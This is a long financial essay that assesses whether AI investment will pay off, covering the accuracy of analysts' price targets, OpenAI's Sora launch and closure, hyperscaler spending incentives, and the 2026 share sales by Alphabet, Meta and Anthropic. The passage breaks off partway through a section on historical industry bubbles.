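Suppose a share trades at $180. An analyst expects the company to earn $8 a share next year and thinks investors should pay 25 times that, so the price target is $200. The $8 may reflect research, such as talks with the company's customers. The multiple of 25 has to account for everything after next year, including growth, competition and the discount rate, and analysts often base it on what investors have recently paid for this share and similar ones.

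Now suppose the share rises to $240, or 30 times forecast earnings. The analyst can tell clients that the share has become too expensive, or can decide that 32 is a fair multiple. The second choice gives a target of $256 without any change in forecast earnings. Citing that target as evidence that $240 is reasonable is circular, because the analyst chose the multiple to fit the higher share price.

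Other analysts discount forecast cash flows. This is less circular in principle, but a small change in the discount rate can bring the result close to the market price.

A target above the current price also doesn't always mean the share is underpriced. If investors require a 9% annual return and a company pays no dividend, a correctly priced $100 share should have an expected price of $109 in a year.

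### How accurate targets have been

Share prices react to changes in analysts' targets. *An Empirical Analysis of Analysts' Target Prices* (Brav and Lehavy, 2003) found this reaction in data from 1997 to 1999, even after allowing for changes in the analyst's rating and earnings forecast. Prices may have reacted because the analysts had discovered something, or because investors expected other people to follow the advice. Over longer periods, targets mostly followed prices. The average target was 28% above the market price, and when the gap moved away from its usual size, analysts restored it by changing their targets, while share prices hardly responded.

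Price targets have been poor forecasts. *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?* (Bradshaw, Brown and Huang, 2013) examined targets from 2000 to 2009. The returns implied by the targets were too high by an average of 15 percentage points, and the average error, whether too high or too low, was 45%. Shares reached their targets at some point during the year in 64% of cases and ended the year at or above them in 38%.

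Chance alone would produce similar success rates. If a share moves at random with a standard deviation of 40% a year, it has about a 65% chance of reaching a price 20% above its starting point at some time during the year, and about a 32% chance of ending the year above that price. Some of the 45% error is also unavoidable, since even an unbiased target for such a share would miss by about 32% on average. Bradshaw and colleagues found that some analysts were consistently better than others, but the differences were small, so an analyst who was right about Nvidia last year deserves only slightly more trust this year.

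FactSet (2025), a financial data company, has more recent figures for the whole S&P 500. It combines analysts' targets for individual companies into a target for the index. From 2005 to 2024, these index targets were 5.9% too high on average. But they were too low in five of the six years from 2019 to 2024, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025). Analysts nearly always predict a rise, so their targets tend to be too high in bad years and too low in booms.

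| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index at the end of 2025, made a year earlier | 6,728 | 6,901 (11 December 2025) | 2.5% too low |
| Index at the end of 2026, made in December 2025 | About 7,970 | 7,297 (4 December 2026) | 9% too high |
| Earnings per share for 2026, made in December 2025 | $311.30 | $367.07 (latest figure) | 15% too low |

The last two rows show how little a target may depend on getting profits right. Analysts badly underestimated 2026 earnings and still overestimated the index. Their index target was about 25.6 times their earnings forecast. If they had known the true earnings and used the same multiple, their target would have been about 9,400, or 29% too high. (Part of the earnings surprise came from gains on investments, which investors may reasonably have ignored.)

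### Forecasts of long-term growth

Whether AI spending pays off depends on profits many years away, so analysts' long-term growth forecasts seem more relevant than twelve-month price targets. But these forecasts usually cover only the next three to five years, and they have been less accurate than forecasts for the next year.

Rafael La Porta (1996), in *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, sorted American shares by analysts' long-term growth forecasts and found that the shares with the highest forecasts later earned the lowest returns. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, La Porta and Andrei Shleifer (2019) repeated the test on data through 2015 in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*. The tenth of shares with the lowest growth forecasts earned about 15% in the following year, compared with about 3% for the tenth with the highest forecasts. Extra risk in the low-forecast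 shares is an unlikely explanation, because the high-forecast shares moved more with the market and should, in standard theory, have earned more.

Bordalo and colleagues argue that analysts overreact to real information about a company's prospects. Suppose 2% of all companies become giants, compared with 8% of companies that have recently grown fast. An analyst who thinks the 8% is 20% is right that fast growers are better prospects, but will still recommend paying too much for them.

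The same four economists found a similar pattern for the whole market in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024). When analysts' long-term forecasts for the S&P 500 were unusually high, growth tended to disappoint and returns tended to be low. This is a reason to be wary of optimistic long-term forecasts for AI companies as a group. Analysts' low forecast for 2026 doesn't remove this concern, because analysts who are too pessimistic about next year can still be too optimistic about the next five years.

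### Conflicts of interest

In December 1998, Henry Blodget, then a little-known analyst at CIBC Oppenheimer, set a price target of $400 for Amazon, whose shares traded at about $240. The shares rose by nearly a fifth that day and passed $400 within a month. Merrill Lynch, a much larger firm, soon hired him.

Banks earned large fees from helping technology companies sell shares, and the companies preferred banks whose analysts praised them. Analysts' pay depended partly on the business they helped win. US regulators alleged that between 1999 and 2001 Blodget publicly recommended internet shares that he disparaged in private emails, and they brought similar charges against Jack Grubman, a telecommunications analyst at Salomon Smith Barney. In April 2003, ten firms settled with the regulators for about $1.4 billion, without admitting or denying the charges. Blodget paid $4 million and Grubman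 paid $15 million, and both accepted lifetime bans from the securities industry.

The settlement required the firms to separate research from investment banking, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, keep analysts out of meetings to win banking business, and pay for independent research for five years. Ratings had already begun to change as new disclosure rules took effect. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber et al., 2006) found that "buy" ratings fell from 74% of the total in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan et al., 2009) found that analysts whose firms did banking business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, though they remained reluctant to issue negative ratings.

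Most of the period that Bradshaw and colleagues studied came after the settlement, and targets were still optimistic, so conflicts over banking fees can't be the whole explanation. Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien (1997) showed in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage* that analysts tend to start covering companies they like and drop those they don't. The average target for a company can then be too high even if every analyst is honest, because the pessimists have stopped covering it.

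Banks earn fees from share sales like Anthropic's and from the hyperscalers' bond sales, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. A bank's "buy" rating on one of these companies is therefore weak evidence, since the bank would probably have issued it even if its analysts had doubts. A "sell" rating is rarer and more informative.

### Earnings forecasts, revisions and disagreement

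Analysts are much better at forecasting the next year's earnings than at forecasting share prices. Yardeni (2026) observes in *Are Analysts Irrationally Exuberant About Both Tech and Non-Tech Earnings?* that their forecasts for the S&P 500 usually track actual earnings closely over the next 52 weeks, but that analysts don't anticipate recessions. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reports that over the past 25 years, earnings forecasts made at the start of a year were 5.9% too high on average, coincidentally the same figure as for index targets. A few years with very large errors, including 2008 and 2020, account for most of that average.

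According to MarketWatch, analysts expect the S&P 500 to earn $427.70 a share in 2027, about 17% more than the latest figure for 2026. If their forecast is too high by the usual 5.9%, earnings will be about $404 a share, and growth will be 10%.

Changes in a forecast can be more useful than its level, because an analyst who is always too optimistic will still raise or lower the forecast when news arrives. Louis Chan, Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Josef Lakonishok tested this in *Momentum Strategies* (1996), using American shares from 1977 to 1993. Shares in the companies whose forecasts had risen most over six months returned about 8 percentage points more over the next six months than shares in those whose forecasts had fallen most, apparently because investors were slow to absorb the revisions.

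Over 20 years, analysts cut their forecasts for a quarter by an average of 4.3% while that quarter was under way, according to FactSet. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) calls this habit a "walk-down", in which analysts start too high and lower their forecasts until the company can beat them. A rise during the quarter is therefore more surprising than it sounds, while companies often beat the final forecast without doing anything unusual.

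The spread of analysts' forecasts also helps show how much weight to give their average. If one company's forecasts run from $7.50 to $8.50 and another's from $4 to $12, both may average $8, but the second average is a much weaker guide. *Differences of Opinion and the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina, 2002) found that the fifth of shares on which analysts disagreed most returned about 9.5 percentage points a year less than the fifth on which they disagreed least. This fits Miller's argument that optimists set the price when pessimists can't easily bet against the shares. The effect was strongest among small companies, so it probably matters less for Nvidia. Close agreement isn't always reassuring, because analysts may all have copied the company's guidance.

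### AI companies before and after the November falls

A large implied gain just after a share price falls may mean only that analysts haven't updated their targets. If a share falls 30% and analysts keep a target that was 40% above the old price, the implied gain grows to 100% (1.4 / 0.7 = 2). *NVIDIA Is at Its 52-Week High and Wall Street Still Wants More* (Jadeja, 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026, Nvidia's shares were at their highest price in a year and analysts' targets implied a further gain of about 40%. By 17 November, the shares had fallen 30% in a month, and analysts still expected them to rise, according to *52 Analysts See This Much Upside for Nvidia Stock. Here's My Take* (Jadeja, 2026).

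The same thing seems to happen across the market. In late March, after a month of falling prices, analysts' targets implied that the S&P 500 would rise 29% in a year, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). Around the start of October, when prices were much higher, FactSet's figure was 20%. Analysts do eventually update their estimates. *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026) reports that in December Germany's DZ Bank cut its estimate of Nvidia's fair value from $240 to $190 but kept its "buy" rating.

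Earnings forecasts did not fall with share prices. *Prognosen rauf statt runter* (2026) reports that by early December analysts expected higher profits from American companies than they had two months earlier, a period when they normally cut forecasts. *芯片股五周跌30%，科技板块估值腰斩，华尔街怎么看？* (樊, 2026) reports that Citi found forecasts for 2027 had held steady through the sell-off. So share prices fell because investors were paying less for each dollar of forecast earnings.

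By 5 November 2026, earnings forecasts for the S&P 500 had risen 34% that year and prices only 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The index's multiple, the ratio of price to forecast earnings, had therefore fallen by about 20% (1.07 / 1.34 ≈ 0.80). The technology sector's multiple fell from 32 in October 2025 to about 17. 樊 notes that this was below the whole index's for the first time since 2017.

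A multiple can fall while investors still believe the forecasts for next year, because they require a higher return or expect slower growth in later years. Analysts' near-term forecasts can't show which is the reason, and slower growth would be much worse news about AI.

Analysts then disagreed. Citi lowered its rating on technology shares to neutral, while Morgan Stanley and UBS called the selling overdone. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, kept a year-end target of 7,900 for the S&P 500, which on 4 December required an 8% rise in less than four weeks. Croucher quotes Dan Ives, a technology analyst, who called selling "the wrong move". Because earnings forecasts were steady, they disagreed mostly about the right multiple of earnings, the subject on which analysts have the least special knowledge.

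Rising forecasts are good evidence that AI suppliers will earn more next year, but much of that profit comes from other companies' spending. EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026) attributes nearly 35% of the index's expected third-quarter earnings growth to these two chip makers. For the fourth quarter, analysts expected earnings to grow by 23.6% at the Magnificent Seven and 30.6% at the other 493 companies, according to EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500's Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026). The 493 include Micron, which sells memory chips for data centres, so their faster growth doesn't necessarily mean that growth is spreading beyond AI. When hyperscalers plan to spend more, analysts raise their forecasts for suppliers whether or not the spending will earn its cost of capital.

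Companies are also beating earnings forecasts by less than they used to. Third-quarter earnings were on track to be 2.7% above estimates, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). This is only a mild warning, because analysts had already raised their forecasts, which made them harder to beat.

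Earnings forecasts for the hyperscalers have a different weakness. Companies deduct the cost of equipment from profits over several years, so next year's profits reflect only a fraction of what they spend on equipment this year. Forecasts of free cash flow count the spending when it happens, so they better indicate how much AI revenue analysts expect, and how soon.

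## What a company's products and spending reveal about its own expectations

Analysts rely heavily on what companies tell them. An AI company's executives know more than any analyst about its unreleased models and its customers' plans, but they have reasons to sound optimistic in public. Some observers therefore look at the products these executives launch and the money they commit, and try to infer what they really expect.

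### The argument from Sora

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app that generates short videos from written descriptions and shows users a feed of other people's. The following month, the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, took the app as a sign that the company had lowered its expectations. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that expected its technology soon to run large parts of the economy would not chase quick money by selling advertisements alongside AI-generated videos.
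2. OpenAI was doing that, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also talking about letting adults generate erotica with ChatGPT.
3. So OpenAI no longer expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon.

The second premise was only partly true at the time. Newport himself says that OpenAI charged for making videos through ChatGPT subscriptions, at $20 or $200 a month. OpenAI began selling advertisements in 2026, but in ChatGPT. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* reports that OpenAI halted the erotica feature, "adult mode", in March 2026.

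The first premise matters more, and Altman had already replied to a similar complaint on X. He wrote that OpenAI mostly needs capital to build AI that can do science (quoted in Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*). He added that almost all of its research effort goes into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Outsiders can't check the claim about research effort, which isn't the same as chips or staff. But the need for capital is a good reply, stronger than Altman made it sound.

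OpenAI's employees had just sold $6.6 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. If the company raised $10 billion at that valuation, new investors would receive 10/510 of it, or about 2%. Managers who believed OpenAI was really worth $2 trillion would think they were giving up $39 billion of shares for that $10 billion, while managers who believed it was worth only $250 billion would think they were giving up $5 billion. Selling shares therefore looks most expensive to the most confident managers, so they have more reason than doubtful ones to raise money from customers and advertisers. This could explain OpenAI's advertising better than it explains Sora, because Sora lost money.

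A confident company might launch such an app for other reasons. Investors who have paid a very high price for OpenAI may expect it to enter every large consumer market, whatever its leaders think about AGI. The app could also produce useful data. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* points out that OpenAI can use likes, views and comments to improve its video models, and that OpenAI wants to build a model that can simulate the physical world. And if a separate product team built the app, its launch may reveal little about what the company's researchers expect.

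OpenAI may also have released the Sora app as a hedge. A company that sees a 60% chance of building AGI within a few years still needs a business in case that effort fails. If that was OpenAI's reason, Sora shows that its leaders were uncertain, which is a much weaker conclusion than Newport's.

How much these replies matter depends on how often a confident company would do the same thing. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's leaders have lost confidence, and that a company that has lost confidence would launch an app like Sora 80% of the time. (All these percentages are made up.)

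| Chance that a confident company launches the app | Likelihood ratio | Observer's new estimate that OpenAI has lost confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16 | 94% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |

Newport's first premise amounts to choosing the top row. Given how much money OpenAI needed, the second row seems closer to the truth.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said he was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so fast to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*. He said that Google had no such plans for Gemini, its own assistant, and felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". But Hassabis works for a competitor that benefits if people trust ChatGPT less, and Google can wait because it already earns huge sums from search advertisements.

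Hassabis's forecast also fits badly with Newport's premise. He thought AGI was still five to ten years away, while people at OpenAI and Anthropic had said it could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. So Google, which was holding back from advertising in its assistant, had the more cautious forecast. Its existing income explains the difference between the two companies better than their confidence in AI does.

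### Closing the app

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Those who saw the app as a desperate attempt to find revenue could now say it had failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, puts the cost at about $1 million a day and reports that users fell from about one million to 500,000. Sacra puts the cost at $15 million a day, at about $1.30 for each ten-second clip. That would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than two for each of the five million people Sacra says used the app in a month. The lower figure seems more plausible, and it comes to about $365 million a year, roughly 1% of the revenue OpenAI has projected for 2026.

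Altman described closing Sora as a sign of commitment. According to Business Today's *"I felt terrible…," said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026), he said that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power on a new generation of automated researchers, and that a few months earlier he hadn't expected that "something very big and important" was about to happen. The closure also ended a $1 billion deal with Disney, so it cost more than an optimistic speech would have.

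Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* offers a third explanation, that OpenAI was tidying up its business before a possible stock market listing. Sora was unprofitable and had drawn complaints about deepfakes and copyright. A week earlier, the head of OpenAI's applications business had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business customers.

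Anyone who takes both Sora's launch and its closure as signs of lost confidence should check what would have changed their mind. If closing Sora is evidence that OpenAI had lost faith in AGI, keeping it open would have been evidence that it hadn't, because an observer's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. But Newport's argument implies that a company that kept running the app would also be showing its doubts. The closure can still be good evidence for a different claim, that people didn't want Sora.

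The closure is better evidence that computing power was scarce. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies were short of it. This is mildly encouraging for data centre owners, because OpenAI had other uses for the chips that it valued more. However, some of those uses were research, which brings in no revenue until it leads to a product people buy.

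### Capability, advertising and profit since then

Newport thought that OpenAI had realised its technology was impressive but not powerful enough to "deliver a new world all at once". But by February 2026, agents could do enough work on their own to frighten investors in software companies, and soon afterwards they could draft most of an economics paper. If OpenAI's leaders had lost confidence in October 2025, they did so just before AI advanced rapidly. This later progress doesn't prove that they were still confident, but it does show that the choice of a consumer product was a poor guide to where the technology was going.

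Newport also wrote that Altman was betting the company on selling advertisements against low-quality videos and pornography. OpenAI's advertising business is small. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) put its revenue at $1 billion a year at the end of August. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the rate rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. That is about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at around $50 billion a year, and less than $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. The rate may fall after the holidays.

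No one yet knows whether OpenAI can make a profit. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that its losses were widening in August as Anthropic overtook it in revenue. Better models won't necessarily make OpenAI profitable, because competitors improve too and better models can cost more to train and run. So Newport could have been wrong about the technology and still be right that OpenAI will struggle to earn back its investment.

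Even if Newport's conclusion were true, it would be weak evidence about whether AI spending will pay off for the companies doing it. Google and Meta became two of the most profitable companies in the world by selling advertising, without automating the economy. Evidence that an AI company is becoming an ordinary advertising business should lower estimates of how much AI will transform the economy, but it might raise estimates of the company's profits.

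### Spending when rivals are spending

Spending seems more informative than a video app because the sums are so large. In January the four largest cloud companies planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October they had raised the total to at least $720 billion. But their executives have given a reason for spending that would apply even if they didn't expect good returns.

In July 2024 an analyst at Barclays asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year, and what return Alphabet expected. According to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Transcript* (2024), Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and gave no figure for the return. On a podcast in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very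 unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk.

Suppose p is the probability that AI becomes a huge business. A company that thinks this way will build if

p × loss from building too little > (1 − p) × loss from building too much

If building too little would cost nine times as much as building too much, the company should build whenever the chance that it will need the capacity is above 10%. Its spending then shows only that its leaders put the chance above 10%. They might think it is 90%, or think it is 15% and expect to waste most of the money.

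Pichai also said that Alphabet could use any surplus data centres elsewhere in its business, since they last a long time. This argument was more convincing when the build-out was smaller. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, roughly a third of what they plan for 2026. Alphabet could probably use a modest surplus for Search and YouTube, but is unlikely to need one several times as large.

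Rivalry can make companies build AI data centres even when they know the returns will be poor. Suppose two cloud companies each have a business worth $100 billion, and each can either spend $100 billion on data centres or build nothing. The table shows what one company will be worth in each case, after subtracting the cost of anything it builds. The same figures apply to its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
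| --- | --- | --- |
| Company holds back | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Company builds | $160 billion | $50 billion |

If the rival holds back, building makes the company worth $160 billion instead of $100 billion, because it takes the rival's customers. If the rival builds, building makes it worth $50 billion instead of $20 billion. Both companies therefore build, and each ends up worth $50 billion, half what it would be worth if neither had built. Together they have spent $200 billion and, before subtracting that cost, added only $100 billion to the value of their businesses. Yet each can truthfully tell its shareholders that it was right to build, because holding back would have left it worth only $20 billion.

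Neither company is too optimistic in this example, since both know exactly what will happen. Suppose instead that demand for AI is much stronger, so that each company is worth $150 billion if both build, and the other figures stay the same. Both companies still build. An outsider who sees them building can't tell from that which case it is, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The real contest may be less harsh than the one in the first table, because the companies can specialise in different customers. If they compete repeatedly, they might also learn to hold back, although competition law forbids them from agreeing to. Nobody outside the companies knows the payoffs, but Pichai's answer suggests he sees the risks much as the second column shows them, with falling behind as the worst outcome.

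In both versions of the game, a company that cut its spending while its rivals kept building would be much more informative, because it would be accepting the risk of falling behind. The reason for the cut also matters. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies were late delivering capacity.

### Which signals are costly to fake

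A company's statements, products and contracts are better evidence of what it expects when misleading signals would be expensive for it. The table ranks some common signals, very roughly, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Signal | What people usually infer | Cost if the inference is wrong | How easily the company or insider can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic statement | Confidence | Very little, unless it amounts to fraud | At once |
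| Consumer app | Doubt about AGI | Staff time and computing power | Within months |
| Long contract for computing power | Confidence | Years of payments for capacity it can't use | By renegotiating, paying to leave or defaulting |
| Insiders selling shares | Doubt | The gains that confident insiders give up | By buying back, perhaps at a higher price |
| Company issuing shares | Doubt | The part of the company that existing owners sell too cheaply | By buying back, perhaps at a higher price |

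Even a large contract for computing power shows confidence only if a company with doubts would find it too expensive to sign. The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that an action separates two types of people only if it is harder or more expensive for one type than for the other. A degree, for instance, can identify productive workers if less productive people find it harder to earn.

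Spending commitments are weaker evidence of a smaller company's expectations, because the company can escape them through bankruptcy. Suppose a model developer worth $20 billion signs a contract to pay $100 billion for computing power over ten years. If demand disappoints, the developer goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose $20 billion, while the data centre's owner and lenders lose most of the rest. If demand is strong, the shareholders keep the profits. So the shareholders might sensibly want the contract even if they thought it would probably fail. The same contract is stronger evidence when a company like Microsoft signs it, because Microsoft would have to keep paying.

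Insiders who sell shares don't necessarily doubt their company, because they often sell for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Suppose an employee's entire savings are $1 million of their employer's shares, which have an even chance of tripling or becoming worthless. If the employee keeps all the shares, the average outcome is $1.5 million. If they sell half, they will end up with either $2 million or $500,000, an average of $1.25 million. Many people would sell half despite the lower average, because it removes the risk of losing everything.

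Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee found in *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (2001) that purchases by American company insiders predicted higher returns, mainly at smaller companies, but sales had no predictive power. Insiders who buy more shares in a company that already pays their salary are taking an extra risk, usually because they expect the price to rise. Given the finding on sales, the $6.6 billion of shares that OpenAI's employees sold in October 2025 is very weak evidence that they had doubts about the company. The sale also looks poorly timed, since OpenAI is now seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

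### Why selling new shares can be a bad sign

An executive may sell shares to diversify personal savings, but a company selling its own shares can't have that motive. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf's *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984) explains why investors may take such a sale as bad news.

In their main example, a company's existing business is worth either $150 or $50. The managers know which, but investors think the two are equally likely. The company needs to raise $100 from new shareholders for an investment that would be worth $20 more than it costs if the existing business is worth $150, or $10 more if it is worth $50.

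If investors expect the company to issue shares in both cases, they value its existing shares at $115, the average of $170 and $60. For their $100, they receive 100/215 of the company, or 46.5%. If the business is good, the whole company is worth $270 after the sale, and the existing shareholders' 53.5% is worth $144, less than the $150 they would have had if the company had done nothing. Managers who act in their interest therefore won't issue shares, even though the investment is worth making. Only a company with a bad business issues shares, so investors who see it doing so learn that its business is worth $50.

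The conclusion depends on how much the investment would add. If it would add $100 in the good case instead of $20, existing shareholders would have $213 after the sale, well above $150. The company would then issue shares in both cases, and investors would learn nothing about its existing business from the sale.

Myers and Majluf's theory implies that companies should use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares last, because the value of safe debt depends much less on what managers know. Later evidence fits the theory moderately well. In *Equity Issues and Offering Dilution* (1986), Paul Asquith and David Mullins found that American industrial companies' shares fell nearly 3% on average when they announced a sale of new shares.

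Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler looked for the same pattern in the whole market in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000). For each year from 1928 to 1997, they calculated

equity share = new shares issued / (new shares issued + new debt issued)

When the equity share was high, the American stock market tended to do badly the following year, and the predicted return was sometimes negative. Investors wouldn't knowingly accept a negative return on risky shares, so Baker and Wurgler concluded that companies sell shares when the whole market is overpriced.

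In *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (2005), Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston objected that the pattern could arise without foresight. If companies sell shares whenever prices have risen a lot and stop when prices fall, most sales will turn out to have happened near the peak, because that is where the rise ended. Baker, Wurgler and Ryan Taliaferro replied in 2006 that simulations showed this effect was much too small to explain the results. But the original study covers only 70 years, including the unusual years around 1929, so it can't give a precise warning about any one year.

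### The share sales of 2026

AI companies have sold a lot of stock in 2026. In June, Alphabet sold about $85 billion of shares, then the largest share sale ever, and the investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought $10 billion of them (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*). SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public the same month. In October, Meta announced a sale of up to $95 billion, and Anthropic went public in November.

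| Company | Size of the sale | Main argument that it signals doubt | Main argument against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, June | $85 billion | It could probably have borrowed more instead | The sale was small compared with the company |
| Meta, October | Up to $95 billion | It still had $82 billion in cash and securities | It announced the sale just after its shares had fallen |
| Anthropic, November | $81.3 billion | Its valuation had risen by about half since May | Existing owners sold very little |

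Alphabet's share sale shows at most that its managers didn't think the shares were extremely cheap, although Myers and Majluf's theory seems to count against a company with such an excellent credit rating. Their example is about a company that sells almost half of itself, while Alphabet sold about 2%. Suppose the market valued Alphabet at $4 trillion, roughly its value in October, and its managers thought it was worth $5 trillion. Selling $85 billion of new shares would then have cost existing shareholders about $21 billion, or 0.4% of the company's value, which managers might accept to avoid more debt. According to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026), the company raised the sale from $80 billion to $85 billion within two days. That suggests buyers were keen, but it is little evidence of what the managers believed.

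Meta hadn't issued new stock since 2013 (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). Four days before it announced the offering, its shares fell 7% after it reported negative free cash flow and said it expected to "continue investing aggressively" (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). A company that only wanted to take advantage of a high price would have preferred to sell before the drop. Meta's $82 billion of cash and securities also seems less comfortable given that it would last about seven months at the company's planned 2026 spending rate of at least $135 billion a year.

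Meta is selling the stock in stages, which gives it room to change its mind. The first stage was worth $35 billion, and Meta plans to sell up to $60 billion more gradually from early 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*). If Meta stops the gradual sale because the price has fallen, that could suggest its managers think the shares have become too cheap. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the first stage. Their interest is poor evidence that the shares are good value, because all three sell chips and Meta is raising the money to build data centres.

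Anthropic's listing is harder to interpret because a private company's first sale of shares has several purposes, such as letting employees sell later. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, which fits the idea that companies sell when prices are high. But chip shares had already fallen far from their June peak, and Anthropic could have charged more, since its shares closed 17% higher on their first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

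Existing owners sold only 2.4% of the 980 million shares in the offering, according to the announcement by Anthropic (2026). At $83 each, their shares brought in about $2 billion, and the company's brought in $79 billion. (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the total, $81.3 billion, as the amount Anthropic raised.) If insiders had been eager to get out, they might have sold more. But insiders usually have to wait after an offering before they can sell, so what they do in 2027 will be more informative.

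Baker and Wurgler's result doesn't show that a wave of share sales in one industry predicts poor returns for that industry, because they measured the whole market and found a link to the whole market's returns. A rough version of their measure for AI companies compares about $276 billion of share sales by the four companies, counting only the first stage of Meta's, with the more than $200 billion of bonds that hyperscalers had issued in the American market by November. That gives an equity share of up to 58%, which looks worrying because American companies as a whole normally issue far more debt than shares. But the two totals cover different companies and leave out loans and bonds sold elsewhere.

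It is also risky to infer that a company is confident because it hasn't sold shares. OpenAI has delayed its expected listing to the first half of 2027, which on Myers and Majluf's theory might mean that its managers think investors undervalue it. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still trying to raise money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After investors showed less interest than it hoped, it cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

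## How earlier technology booms ended, and for whom

The last premise in the argument from share prices to AI profits is that investors' pooled expectations are reliable. Nobody can check this for AI yet, because most of the expected profits are years away. But earlier technologies also attracted huge investments, and we know how those turned out. Investors often predicted correctly that the technology would matter but misjudged how much of the gain they would keep.

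### What counts as a bubble

People often call any steep rise in prices a bubble. Economists usually mean something narrower: the price exceeds the present value of the cash that a sensible buyer would expect from the asset, and people pay the excess because they hope to resell at a higher price. Wang and Chen write this as

price = fundamental value + bubble

Investors who know about the bubble may still hold the share if they expect the bubble to grow fast enough. Suppose a share worth $100 trades at $150, investors require 10% a year, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that the extra $50 disappears. The bubble must be worth $55 on average next year, so if it survives it has to grow to

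$55 / 0.8 = $68.75

That is a rise of 37.5% in one year, which hardly any company's profits could match for long. The share price therefore rises faster and faster as the bubble becomes a larger part of it. Some statistical tests look for this acceleration.

A price can also prove far too high even when there was no bubble, because a price that correctly averaged the possible outcomes looks too high if a bad one happens. The economic historian Gareth Campbell points out in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) that anyone can see afterwards that a price rose and fell. Showing that it exceeded fundamental value requires establishing what investors should have expected at the time.

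Eugene Fama objects that people identify bubbles only after they burst. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) set out to test that definition. Fama's example is Robert Shiller, who warned in December 1996 that American share prices were high. Prices then doubled, but by October 2002 they had fallen nearly all the way back. Shiller had a point about the level of prices, but anyone who followed his warning would have had to wait almost six years to see it borne out.

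### What followed when an industry's shares doubled

Greenwood and colleagues looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases. In 21 of them the shares crashed, which the study defined as falling by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

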